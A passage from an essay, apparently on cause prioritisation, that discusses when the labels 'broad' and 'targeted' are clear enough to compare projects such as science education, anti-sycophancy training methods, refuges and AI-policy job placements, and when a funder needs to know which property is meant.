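The labels also work well when one project is broader than the other on every property that matters to the decision. For example, calling general science education broad and a training method against sycophancy targeted will be understood, because science education ranks as broader however the properties are weighted.

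The terms "broad" and "targeted" also work well enough when people are discussing only one property and everyone knows which one. Two engineers discussing back-up plans can use "broad" to mean "many independent paths" without confusion, until someone joins them who uses it to mean "many scenarios".

A funder needs more than the label if her decision would change when "broad" meant one of the other properties. It probably wouldn't change if she were choosing between the school for gifted children and asteroid defence, but it might well if she were choosing between refuges and a programme that places people in government jobs relevant to AI, because which of those two is broader depends on the property.
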